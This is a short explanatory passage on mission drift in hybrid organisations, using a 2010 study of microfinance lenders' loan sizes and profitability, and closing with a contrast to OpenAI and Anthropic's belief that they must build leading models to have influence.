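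Researchers have studied drift most directly in hybrid organisations, which combine a social aim with a business. Microfinance lenders are a common example, since they make small loans to poor people but must cover their costs. In a 2010 study, Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm examined 11 years of data from lenders in many countries, treating larger loans as a sign that a lender was abandoning poor customers. The average loan had not grown across the industry, but lenders that became more profitable tended to make larger loans. This supports Weisbrod's worry about commercial income in some organisations, but it doesn't show that drift is inevitable.

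Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift, since loans may grow because a lender's existing customers have become richer. A microfinance lender that stays small or grows slowly can still serve poor borrowers as its founders intended, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must build leading models to have any influence.
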